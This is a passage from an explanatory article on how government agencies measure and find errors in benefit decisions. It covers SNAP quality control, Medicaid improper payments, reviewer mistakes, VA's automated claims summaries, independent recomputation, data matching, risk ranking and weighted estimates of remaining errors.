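Unlike the one-time survivor benefits review, SNAP's quality control is continuous. Every month each state samples households that receive benefits, and it separately samples refusals, suspensions and terminations. States review about 1,000 cases a year on average, according to *Key Takeaways*, a briefing note from the National Governors Association.

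Federal staff then recheck about half of the state reviews, because state reviewers can make mistakes and their employers benefit from a low error rate. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* sets each state a target of 150 to 400 rechecks for households on benefits and 75 to 160 for refusals and terminations. A state that disagrees with a federal finding normally has 20 days to ask for a decision by an arbitrator who was not directly involved in the recheck.

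USDA combines the two sets of results with a statistical method called regression. In a simplified example with invented figures, a state reviews 1,000 files and finds errors worth 5.0 percent of the benefits. Federal staff recheck 400 of those files. The state had found errors worth 4.8 percent in those 400, but they find 5.5 percent. The difference of 0.7 points suggests that the state's reviewers missed some errors, so it is added to the state's 5.0 percent, giving an adjusted rate of 5.7 percent for the whole sample. The estimate uses all 1,000 files but corrects for what the state's reviewers tend to miss.

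The national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, slightly lower than the year before. It is an average of the state rates, weighted by each state's share of total benefits. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, and these totaled $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026).

Under a new law, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of their residents' benefits, in most cases as early as October 2027. The 2025 rates are the first that can count. Nebraska's was 5.9 percent, according to the state health department's release *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. If this were a simple share of 1,000 cases, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. The real margin is different, because the rate measures money and errors vary in size, but it is unlikely to be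 as small as 0.1 points. A different sample of households could therefore have given Nebraska a rate of 6 percent or more. For a state whose residents receive $1 billion a year in benefits, reaching 6 percent would cost at least $50 million.

States have questioned whether such small samples represent all their households. A random sample of 1,000 is about as informative in California as in Nebraska, so the small share of households sampled is not a problem in itself. The stronger objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to justify a large penalty at a fixed threshold. The government could reduce this problem by paying for larger samples in states near the threshold, or by making the penalty rise gradually with the error rate.

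### Medicaid: missing paperwork in the error rate

For Medicaid, CMS sampled 47,807 claims over three years of reviews, covering about a third of the states each year. It estimated that 6.12 percent of federal spending on the programme, or $37.39 billion, was improper, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.73 to 6.51 percent.

This is a precise estimate of a very broad category. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) counts a payment as improper if the person was ineligible, but also if the state has no record of a required check on the person's income. It cautions that the rate is not a measure of fraud. The detailed data allow the total to be split by cause:

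| Cause | Share of improper payments | Share of all federal Medicaid spending |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information to determine eligibility | 44.8 percent | 2.7 percent |
| State did not carry out a required renewal check | 4.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Other missing information, including checks on providers | 22.2 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Person ineligible for the programme or service | 16.7 percent | 1.0 percent |
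| Other known losses | 5.4 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Right amount to the right recipient, but a rule broken | 5.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Underpayments | 0.7 percent | less than 0.1 percent |

Reviewers established that about 1 percent of spending went to people who were ineligible for the programme or for the service they received. If everyone in the first two rows were also ineligible, the figure would be about 4 percent. Missing records therefore add about 3 percentage points of uncertainty, while the confidence interval is less than 1 point wide. CMS could narrow the interval by sampling more claims, but it would still have to find out whether those people were eligible to remove the uncertainty from missing records.

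Reviewers recorded 1,049 eligibility errors in the sampled Medicaid claims. In 780, they could not determine whether the person was eligible, usually because the state had not verified something or had not kept the documents. They concluded that the person did not qualify for Medicaid, on financial or other grounds, in only 81. CMS attributed 696 of the errors to caseworkers and 219 to computer systems.

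A rate like this can also change when paperwork rules do. Medicaid's rate rose from 5.09 percent in 2024 to 6.12 percent in 2025. CMS attributes the increase to the end of pandemic exemptions, after which states again had to renew people's eligibility and recheck providers. These duties give states more chances to leave something undocumented, so the increase does not show that more ineligible people received care. Such changes would be easier to interpret if agencies published separate rates for confirmed errors and unresolved cases.

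### Why an election audit needs so few ballots

Election officials can sometimes confirm a result from 10 million ballots by examining fewer than a hundred. In one form of risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting machines' record of each one. They continue until they have strong evidence that the declared winner won, and if they don't get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit, often 5 or 10 percent, is the greatest chance that the audit will leave a wrong winner in place. Colorado has run such audits statewide since 2017.

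Suppose the machines report that one of two candidates won by 55 percent to 45, a lead of 1 million votes. Each ballot that a machine switched from the loser to the winner added two votes to the lead, so the reported winner can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 500,000 ballots, or 5 percent. In that case, a random sample of 59 ballots would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one misread ballot, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95. If all 59 match the machines' readings, the officials can confirm the winner at a risk limit of 5 percent. Real audits use more complex formulas that allow for a few mismatches. If the lead were only 10,000 votes, the officials would need to sample about 6,000 ballots, because misreading just 0.05 percent could have changed the result.

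A benefits agency can use the same reasoning to show that its error rate is below a ceiling. If auditors read 299 of the invented agency's files and find no errors, they can state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of its decisions are wrong. Reading the files takes about 150 hours. The agency's true error rate is 0.1 percent, so it has a 74 percent chance of passing. The auditors must decide in advance what they will do if they find an error. If they kept drawing new samples until one was clean, even an agency with an error rate above 1 percent would eventually pass.

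Each of the 10,000 wrong decisions at the invented agency affects a different person, and the agency's accuracy in other cases does not help them. This differs from an election, where a few thousand misread ballots may not change who takes office. Auditors who read 299 of the agency's files will most likely find none of the people affected. If they read 96,000, they will know the error rate to within a fifth of its true value but will have found only about 96 of those people. The survivor benefits auditors found nine decisions with payment errors, and their best estimate was that about 400 more were in files they never opened. Sampling suspicious cases would find more of the people affected for the same effort.

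## Mistakes made by the people who check

A sample of 96,000 files measures the invented agency's error rate to within a fifth only if the reviewers make no mistakes. Real reviewers miss some errors and mark some correct decisions as wrong. When errors are rare, most of the decisions they mark as wrong may be correct.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 of an agency's files, 10 of which contain a wrong decision. If they catch 90 percent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flag 1 percent of the correct files, they will flag 9 files with errors and about 100 without. Only about 8 percent of the roughly 109 flagged files contain real errors. An auditor who reported the share of flagged files as the error rate would put it at about 1.09 percent, roughly eleven times the true rate of 0.1 percent.

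If 10 percent of the decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would mark 900 real errors and 90 correct files. That is 9.9 percent of all files, very close to the true error rate.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reports that one or two in every 1,000 changes to the bank details for veterans' payments are fraudulent, according to testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). If investigators misjudged 1 percent of the genuine changes, they would block five to ten genuine changes for every fraudulent one.

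### Correcting the count

Auditors who know how often their reviewers go wrong can correct for it. Let p be the true error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly mark. The share of all files they mark, q, consists of the errors they catch and their false alarms:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the invented agency, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate.

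The correction works here because the auditors have exactly the right value for f. A small mistake in that value ruins it:

| Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected error rate | People wronged among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 percent | 0.21 percent | 21,000 |
| 1.0 percent | 0.10 percent | 10,000 |
| 1.1 percent | −0.01 percent | −1,200, which is impossible |

Nearly all of the 1.09 percent consists of false alarms, so subtracting slightly too much makes the corrected rate negative. A negative result means that these reviewers cannot measure a rate this low in a single reading, not that the agency makes no errors. If 10 percent of decisions were wrong, assuming a false alarm rate of 1.1 percent instead of 1.0 would only change the corrected rate from 10 to 9.9 percent.

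To measure f, the share of correct files that reviewers wrongly flag, to within 0.1 percentage points, the agency would have to test its reviewers on about 38,000 files that it knows to be correct. This would take 12 reviewer-years, and the margin would still be as large as the rate of wrong decisions that the agency wants to measure.

### A second review of the marked files

Reducing the number of false alarms takes much less work. Suppose a second reviewer, who has the same error rates but makes mistakes independently of the first, reads only the 109 marked files. This reviewer will confirm about 8 of the 9 real errors and only 1 of the 100 false alarms. The second review adds about 55 hours to the original 5,000 and leaves 9 marked files, almost 90 percent of which are real errors.

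The second review also makes the correction usable, because the two reviewers together wrongly mark only 0.01 percent of correct decisions. If the auditors again assume a false alarm rate of 1.1 percent for each reviewer, the corrected estimate is 0.097 percent instead of a negative number.

But the second review cannot recover the error that the first reviewer missed, because that file is among the 9,891 that nobody marked. It also loses about one real error that the second reviewer wrongly clears. To find the missed errors, someone has to read every file again. A third reviewer can then settle the cases in which the first two disagree:

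| Method for 10,000 files | Errors found, out of 10 | False alarms left | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| One review, then a second review of marked files | 8.1 | 1 | 5,055 |
| Two reviews of every file, with a third for disagreements | 9.7 | 3 | 10,100 |

SNAP forbids rechecking only the marked files because doing so can lower the measured error rate but never raise it. Auditors who use this method should estimate how many errors the two reviews missed and add them to the count. In this example, the reviews catch 81 percent of errors and find 8.1, so the estimated total is 10.

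This depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If half of the 100 false alarms came from an ambiguous instruction that both reviewers misread in the same way, about 50 would remain after the second review, and only 14 percent of the files still marked would contain real errors.

### Reading the summary instead of the file

Reviewers may share a mistake because they rely on the same software. Many agencies have software that summarizes long files for staff. A reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. Suppose 3 of 10 errors arose because the summary omitted a document. A reviewer who normally catches 90 percent of errors will catch about 6 of the other 7 and none of those 3. A second reviewer who relies on the same summary will miss the same 3.

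VA began testing such summaries in December 2021, starting with veterans who claimed that their high blood pressure had worsened. The software extracted blood pressure readings and medication from medical records and listed them on a sheet for the rater, the employee who decided the claim. The sheet carried a warning that the software did not search every source and that the rater had to check the rest. Raters told the auditors that, despite the warning, there was a risk of deciding from the sheet alone.

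VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined two random batches of 30 claims. In the first, the sheets for 11 claims (37 percent) were deficient. Managers said they had since changed the search software and encouraged the auditors to look at more claims. In the second batch, 17 (57 percent) were deficient. Batches of 30 are too small to show that the sheets had become worse, but there was no sign of improvement. One sheet listed a reading from 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented several oxygen levels as blood pressure.

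In one case the sheet showed two readings, one high enough for a larger benefit. The veteran's medical records contained a third reading from the same day, which was not high enough. The rater appeared to have used only the two on the sheet, and granted an increase that the full evidence did not support. The omission helped this veteran, but a missing high reading could have cost him money.

Raters decided 16 of the 60 claims wrongly, or about 27 percent. VA OIG blamed these errors mostly on unclear guidance rather than on the faulty sheets. For example, a project leader had written in an email that one reading could be enough to decide a claim, but VA's manual required three when a doctor examined a veteran for such a claim. VA's lawyers later advised that the law did not prohibit relying on one reading, while its health service gave a medical opinion that one was not enough. In January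 2023 officials settled on three. VA staff then reviewed 35 automated cases that raters had decided on a single reading and found that 27 needed correction.

The checks on the sheets failed too. Quality staff at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) had checked most of the sheets in the auditors' first batch and reported 100 percent accuracy. A contractor later found errors in all 37 sheets it checked. Managers could not explain why their staff had found none, but one suggested that the staff lacked expertise in automation. No formula can correct such a review. If reviewers mark no errors, s and f are both zero, and the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by zero.

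VBA's ordinary quality checks had covered the decisions in only three of the project's 183 claims, and found no errors. Even with 27 percent of decisions wrong, three claims chosen at random have a 39 percent chance of all being decided correctly.

### What happened to the tool

VA expanded the project into a tool called Automated Decision Support, which now covers more than 170 medical diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news site about the military. By 17 December 2025, VA OIG had closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. The 2023 figures therefore describe an early version of the tool.

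VA officials emphasise that people still make every decision. Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told Congress in spring 2026 that the tool "will not deny a claim". Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* reports that she also described screens showing staff which requirements the evidence has satisfied. Such a screen shows a conclusion as well as the evidence, so a hurried rater has even less reason to open the file than one who sees a list of readings.

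Former rater Jason Anderson told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed. Representative Nikki Budzinski said at a July 2026 hearing that VA's automation and AI tools often produced incorrect information and slowed the work, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. VA employees made similar complaints in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). Daily users are well placed to describe how a tool fails, but their accounts do not show how often it does.

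GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that Devlin put accuracy over the previous 12 months at 93.95 percent, the highest in two years. This figure counts each medical issue separately. VA's accuracy for whole claims was 83.31 percent, and Democrats in Congress argued that the higher figure made the department's performance look better than it was. VBA's Sandra Flint replied that counting by issue shows more precisely where the problems are, because the whole-claim measure counts a claim as wrong if it contains a single mistake.

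The accuracy rates by issue and by claim can differ and both be right. If each claim contains three issues and staff decide each issue correctly 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, they will get all three right in 83 percent of claims. The rate by issue is more useful for finding faults, but veterans want to know whether VA decided everything correctly, and the rate by claim comes closer to measuring that.

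Neither figure shows whether the tool helped, because both include claims processed with and without it. Accuracy by issue was closer to 97 percent in spring 2022, before VA hired about 10,000 new employees. Some of the recent improvement may come from those employees gaining experience.

The figures also depend on what VA's reviewers count as an error. An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS for *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) that the reviewers use a limited checklist, while the office's auditors look for any conflict with law or policy and find a higher error rate. The 2026 audit of automated survivor benefits also found that the checklist left out legal requirements. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, would rather judge VA by its appeals. NOTUS reports that 9,600 of the more than 10,000 appeals a federal court received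 in fiscal year 2025 contained errors. But appeals, like complaints, are not a representative sample of all decisions.

### An employee who approved 85,300 decisions

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) office in Philadelphia, one senior employee authorised about 85,300 benefit decisions in three years, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025). That was about 19 times the national average for the job. The employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each decision, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same role.

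VA OIG took a random sample of 32 decisions from the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27. Some errors led to wrong payments, while others were procedural and did not affect benefits. VA OIG concluded that some errors probably occurred because the employee did not open the necessary documents. It estimated that the errors caused at least $2.2 million in improper payments over those six months.

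The head of the Philadelphia office defended the arrangement, saying that the employee mostly handled simple claims and that a supervisor screened them first for certain errors. That could explain some of the speed, but not errors in 27 of 32 files. The office also had a reason to tolerate the practice, since this employee contributed more than 35 percent of its annual target for completed claims.

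Around October 2023 a manager limited the employee to eight to ten authorisations an hour. The limit still left only six to eight minutes per claim, and the employee sometimes exceeded it. Nobody checked whether the employee was opening the files. Two later internal reviews examined the volume of work but not which documents the employee had opened.

The employee nevertheless met VBA's quality standard in all three years. Reviewers generally checked three random cases a month, or 108 in three years, which was about one in 800. The small sample was a weakness, but it cannot explain the result. If 84 percent of the files contained errors throughout, three random files would all be free of errors less than 1 percent of the time. Either the reviewers missed most of the errors, or the standard did not count them.

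### The human baseline

The realistic alternative to an automated system is trained staff, although critics sometimes compare such systems with a perfect one. The error rate of staff who do the same work is called the human baseline, and it can be high. Employees of the Social Security Administration misprocessed about 27,000 of 71,000 "critical payments" in fiscal year 2023, according to SSA OIG's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026).

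The 38 percent error rate applies only to critical payments, which are for special situations such as dire need, court orders and missing monthly benefits. Employees have to adjust some of the records for these payments by hand. The auditors estimate that about 8,100 of the errors led to wrong payments, which is at most 11 percent of the critical payments. The errors also caused about 10,500 people to receive annual benefit statements with the wrong total.

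Software usually handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to staff. If the software gets 0.1 percent of routine claims wrong and staff get 10 percent of emergency claims wrong, an auditor can't tell from those rates which would do better on the same claims. To find out, an agency could take a random set of claims, have staff and software decide each one separately, and have reviewers judge both answers without knowing which came from the software. The agency should also test staff who use the software, because they may do worse than either alone if they accept its mistakes and override its correct answers.

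Suppose such a test showed that staff at the invented agency would get 2 percent of its decisions wrong. Their errors would affect 200,000 people a year, compared with 10,000 for the software. That would be a good reason to keep the software, but the agency would still have to find and compensate the 10,000 people affected by its errors.

### Making reviews more reliable

A second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, just as reviewers should not see the system's answer. A second reviewer who receives only marked files can infer the first one's verdict. The agency can prevent this by mixing the 109 marked files with 109 unmarked ones, which takes another 55 hours.

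To measure how many errors reviewers miss, the agency can plant files with known errors among their ordinary work. Airport security tests screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to some X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 82 and 95 percent. Finding 100 natural errors would require reviewing about 100,000 files. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including documents missing from a summary, or the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The agency needs to test AI reviewers in the same way, and it must keep all planted files out of its live system so that nobody loses a benefit because of them.

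When two reviewers read the same files, agencies often report the percentage on which they agree. This figure can be very misleading when errors are rare. If two of the invented agency's reviewers each read all 10,000 files, they will agree on 98 percent of them, mostly because both leave correct files unmarked. At least one reviewer will mark 209 files, but both will mark only 9 of these. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, is only 0.07 here. Kappa tends to be low when errors are rare, even if reviewers are fairly good, so the agency should publish the counts as well.

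Examining why reviewers disagree can also reveal unclear rules. In the blood pressure project, one VA quality reviewer treated a decision based on a single reading as an error, while another accepted a similar decision. A third reviewer could have settled each case, but the agency also had to decide whether a single reading was enough. Even when reviewers agree, they may both be wrong because they misread the same instruction in the same way.

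Reviewers who use a machine summary should first read the file and note the facts that matter, then use the summary to catch anything they overlooked. In the blood pressure case, this would probably have revealed the third reading. Reading the whole file uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save. An agency that doesn't have time to do this for every file could do it for a random sample and use the result to estimate how often the summaries leave out something important.

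Reviewers need enough time to check each case properly. NOTUS reports that in a survey of lawyers who draft decisions for VA's appeals board, 93 percent said higher quotas left them no time for a completely fresh review. Their union branch commissioned the survey, and people who dislike a quota have a reason to emphasise its harm. But one of the lawyers described a specific effect, saying that colleagues sent cases back after finding the first mistake instead of looking for others. An agency can find a reasonable limit on cases per hour by planting errors in case files at several workloads and seeing where the catch rate starts to fall. It should also log which documents reviewers open, because an hourly limit does not stop someone from approving a file unread and waiting before starting the next one.

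## Searching millions of decisions for rare errors

Even a careful reviewer who reads files at random needs about 500 hours to find one of the invented agency's wrong decisions. To find most of the 10,000 people it wronged, the agency has to choose which files to open. It can do this with a screen, a quick test that covers every decision and marks some for a case check.

Agencies often know roughly how many errors they make without knowing who is affected. DWP, the British benefits department, estimated from a random sample that it overpaid £6.35 billion in 2024–25 through Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In the same year it recorded only £1.35 billion of overpayments against 1 million identified claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Some of the recorded debts may date from earlier years,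 so the two amounts may not cover exactly the same payments, but they suggest that DWP traces only about a fifth of the overpaid money to individual claimants.

### What a screen finds and what it leaves hidden

Suppose the agency's screen flags 80 percent of wrong decisions and 2 percent of correct ones. It would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions and 199,800 of the 9.99 million correct ones. About 4 percent of the 207,800 flagged files would contain an error.

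The same calculation works for any screen. Let p be the share of all decisions that are wrong, s the share of wrong decisions that the screen catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of correct decisions that it marks (its false alarm rate). The screen marks p × s of all decisions rightly and (1 − p) × f wrongly, so:

share of marked files that are wrong = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For the agency this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.01998), or 3.8 percent. About 96 percent of the files the screen marks contain no error, but reviewers who read the marked files find one error per 26 files instead of one per 1,000. Reading all the marked files takes about 65 reviewer-years, compared with 3,125 for reading everything.

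When errors are rare, the workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate. This table keeps the sensitivity at 80 percent:

| Correct decisions marked | Files marked | Share of them wrong | Files per error found | Reviewer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 18,000 | 44 percent | 2 | 6 |
| 2 percent | 207,800 | 4 percent | 26 | 65 |
| 5 percent | 507,500 | 1.6 percent | 63 | 159 |

A screen also makes reviewers' own mistakes less damaging. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors and wrongly flag 1 percent of correct files would report 7,200 real errors and about 2,000 false ones from the marked files. So 78 percent of the errors they report would be real, compared with 8 percent if they read files at random.

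The files of the other 2,000 people are among about 9.8 million unmarked files, or 1 in 4,900. The agency would have to read about 14,700 unmarked files at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This would take one reviewer more than four and a half years.

False alarms can also hurt people if the agency acts on a mark before anyone checks it. DWP uses a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances and pauses payment of high-scoring requests until a caseworker responds. If the invented agency did this with every marked decision, it would delay payments to almost 200,000 people to help 8,000.

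### Four ways to search

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing every case with an independently written program | Stored inputs and the law in force on each date | Coding mistakes and outdated limits | Wrong inputs, and misreadings of the law that both programs share |
| Comparing every case with a second data source | Records with a separate origin, and reliable matching | Wrong or outdated facts, and people the system overlooked | People and facts that the second source does not cover |
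| Ranking cases by risk | Many past cases with known answers | Errors that resemble earlier ones | New kinds of error |
| Using complaints and appeals | People who know about the decision and can contest it | Any error that the person notices and objects to | People who stay silent, and most errors in the person's favour |

### Recomputing every case

A second team recomputes the agency's decisions by writing its own program from the law, without looking at the agency's, and running it on the stored inputs of all 10 million cases. Reviewers then examine only the cases where the two programs give different results. The computing costs almost nothing, so most of the expense is in writing the program and investigating the differences.

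This method is very good at finding outdated figures. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) applied the previous year's American tax law to a set of invented tax returns, and the tax on half of them changed by at least 1 percent. A second program with the right figures would expose such a mistake at once.

Bae's main test shows how hard it is to get a low false alarm rate. He wrote a program to decide which Korean companies legally counted as small or medium-sized, and its answers matched 89 percent of 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies about their own status. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third seemed to arise because the program left out a rule on companies' independence from larger groups. Another quarter seemed to involve companies that had used up a grace period before the data began. Most of the disagreements therefore seemed to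 come from missing facts, although Bae had no ownership records to confirm this. If the invented agency's second program agreed with the first only 89 percent of the time, reviewers would have to check 1.1 million cases to find at most 10,000 errors. Recomputation is practical only if the second program has all the facts that the law requires.

Disagreements can also reveal where the law is unclear. Two readings of a transitional rule led to different results for 189 of the Korean statements. The companies had followed Bae's reading in 130 and the other reading in 59. That shows how most companies understood the rule, but only a court can settle which reading is right.

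Both programs will wrongly find that the claimant Ana earned too much, because they start from the same database figure, which records her pay of £1,240 as £7,240. They can also share a mistaken rule. A second Robodebt program that also averaged annual income would have confirmed Liam's false debt of $5,525.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested for this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile defence system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program then ran on a million test cases, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates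 if they had failed independently. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson did not think that any of the shared faults they described came from an unclear specification.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding tools. They found 429 shared failures, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using different tools, models and programming languages did not remove the overlap. Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which was responsible for more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures per million cases.

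These experiments involved geometry, so the overlap may differ for benefit rules. Shared mistakes may even be more likely with law, because two teams can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Bae describes a study in which legally trained people turned the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms. If an agency's teams agree on definitions in advance, reviewers will have fewer disagreements to investigate, but both programs are more likely to contain the same misreading.

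If two programs seldom fail, testing can't show that they fail independently, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose the agency wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that its programs are both wrong in fewer than one case in a million. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 3 million cases without finding a shared error, which would take more than 900 reviewer-years.

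The French government has an online simulator that uses coded rules to estimate what family benefits people can claim. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, describes a separate program written from 27 articles of the social security code and executive orders. Its results matched the simulator's in the cases tested. But the simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so the comparison could not check the results for those families. In later work on housing benefits, according to Bae, researchers using Catala found hidden choices of interpretation through legal analysis and interviews rather than by comparing outputs.

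### Comparing every case with a second source

A second data source can reveal wrong inputs that recomputation misses. If employers send payroll data electronically, a simple comparison would show that Ana's employer reported £1,240. The same method works as a forward check when an agency compares death registrations with its payments to find people like Josef, whose pension continued after he died.

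Sometimes the agency already has the data needed to catch an error. DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it did not account for income from other benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP's records show which other benefits a claimant receives, yet it classifies some of these overpayments as claimant error. The auditors consider them official error. Comparing the records automatically could prevent most of these overpayments, but they make up less than 1 percent of DWP's £9.9 billion total.

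Larger errors often involve facts that aren't recorded in any convenient source. In 2024–25 the main causes of Universal Credit overpayments were undeclared earnings (mostly from self-employment), partners and savings. Together they made up almost 60 percent of the total. Payroll data would reveal few of these cases. DWP is developing a way for claimants to let it see their bank balances, which could help with savings but won't show whether someone lives with a partner.

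Faulty matching can produce more disagreements than real errors do. If the invented agency linked 0.5 percent of people to the wrong record, it could create up to 50,000 false disagreements, five times the number of wrong decisions. When the National Audit Office visited a DWP service centre, it saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match one claimant's records. Citizenship checks on American voter rolls have the same problem on a much larger scale.

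Staff also have to investigate the cases that a search flags. The National Audit Office's 2025 review of data analytics found that British departments had not always provided the best number of staff to review flagged payments. Of the 14 government projects it examined, 11 were designed to detect errors after payment, when the department must try to recover the money.

### Ranking cases by risk

A risk model uses past cases to identify features that tend to accompany errors. It then scores every current case, and reviewers start with the highest scores. The agency can stop reviewing when errors become too rare to justify the work.

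Rare errors give the model few examples to learn from. To find 1,000 confirmed errors by sampling files at random, the invented agency would have to read about a million files, or more than 300 reviewer-years of work. It could train the model on complaints or earlier investigations instead, but the model would then learn which errors people had noticed or looked for. If investigators had mostly checked self-employed claimants, the model would overestimate the risk of error in those claimants' files.

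SNAP is better suited to this kind of search because errors are common and states already review random samples of households. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used these reviews to simulate checks before payment. He trained a model on data from 2022 and 2023, including household size, income and housing costs, and used it to rank households from 2024 by their risk of error. In the simulation, 26 states and the District of Columbia started with an error rate of 6 percent or more, the level at which states will have to pay part of the benefit costs. Checking the riskiest households first brought 25 of these 27 below 6 percent, but the District stayed above it under all the main approaches.

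A reviewer can use a risk score to choose which file to open, but not to find the error in it. Chohlas-Wood also simulated software that flags a specific discrepancy in a file, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. Ranking by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining the ranking with these flags. This result depends on his assumptions about how accurate the flags are and how quickly reviewers can check them. Nobody has yet tested those assumptions on real case files.

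Auditors can also use a simple rule to choose which files to open, and a narrow rule can save a lot of work. DWP has searched past claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, after several tribunal and court rulings changed how it should assess them. For one ruling, it selected people with a psychiatric condition whose earlier assessment had a particular result. It reviewed 350,000 cases and made 48,000 payments, or about one for every seven cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026). For two other rulings, it searched much broader groups, including people with any neurological disease. By November 2022 it had reviewed about 1.1 million cases for one of these rulings and 990,000 for the other, but had made about 8,400 payments, or one for every 130 cases at most, according to a written answer from the UK Parliament. A smaller search of 44,000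 cases led to fewer than 100 payments, according to DWP's *PIP administrative exercise completion statistics*.

### Using complaints and appeals

Using appeals to find errors adds little work, because the agency has to decide them anyway. Suppose 10 percent of the people it wronged appeal, along with 0.5 percent of everyone else. The agency will receive about 51,000 appeals, of which 1,000, or 2 percent, will involve a wrong decision. It will review 51 files for each error it finds, about twice as many as with the screen, and will miss the other 9,000 people it wronged.

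Appeals can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. In the search that led to 48,000 disability payments, DWP changed about 390 of its review decisions after claimants challenged them, according to DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM*. Those claimants received an average of about £7,200 each, although DWP had already reviewed their cases to correct an earlier error. Problems with data collection prevented DWP from reporting how many challenges it had decided, so nobody can calculate the success rate.

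Appeals are most useful for finding groups of errors. If successful appeals about earnings rise from 10 a month to 60 after a software update, the agency has good reason to examine the update. It can notice this only if it records the cause of each successful appeal and the version of the rule involved. It also has to act on what it learns. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even though tribunal members rejected its income averaging many times.

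The agency can get more from this method by stating the key figures in every notice. If Ana's letter said that the agency had used March earnings of £7,240, she could see the mistake in seconds. Few reviewers could check her pay so easily. But stating the figures will not help people who can't read the letter or are afraid to reply.

### Estimating how many errors remain

A search for errors produces a biased set of files, but the agency can still estimate its overall error rate if it also opens some files at random. The chance of selection can differ from file to file, as long as the agency knows it. As in the survivor benefits audit, the agency weights each file by 1 divided by its chance of selection. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces it to a 1952 proposal by Horvitz and Thompson.

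Suppose a town council makes 1,000 decisions, and a risk score puts 100 of them in a high-risk group. The council checks half of that group and one in 20 of the others:

| Group | Decisions | Files read | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Low risk | 900 | 45 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The estimate is 40 errors, or 4 percent of all decisions. Without weights, the council would divide 11 errors by 95 files and report almost 12 percent.

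If the council had read only high-risk files, it could not have estimated the overall error rate with any weighting. A file's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, which is undefined for the low-risk files because their chance would have been zero. The council would have found the same 10 errors whether the other 900 decisions contained no errors or 200. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) therefore assumes that every chance of selection is known and above zero. It also warns that very small chances lead to large weights, which make an estimate unstable.

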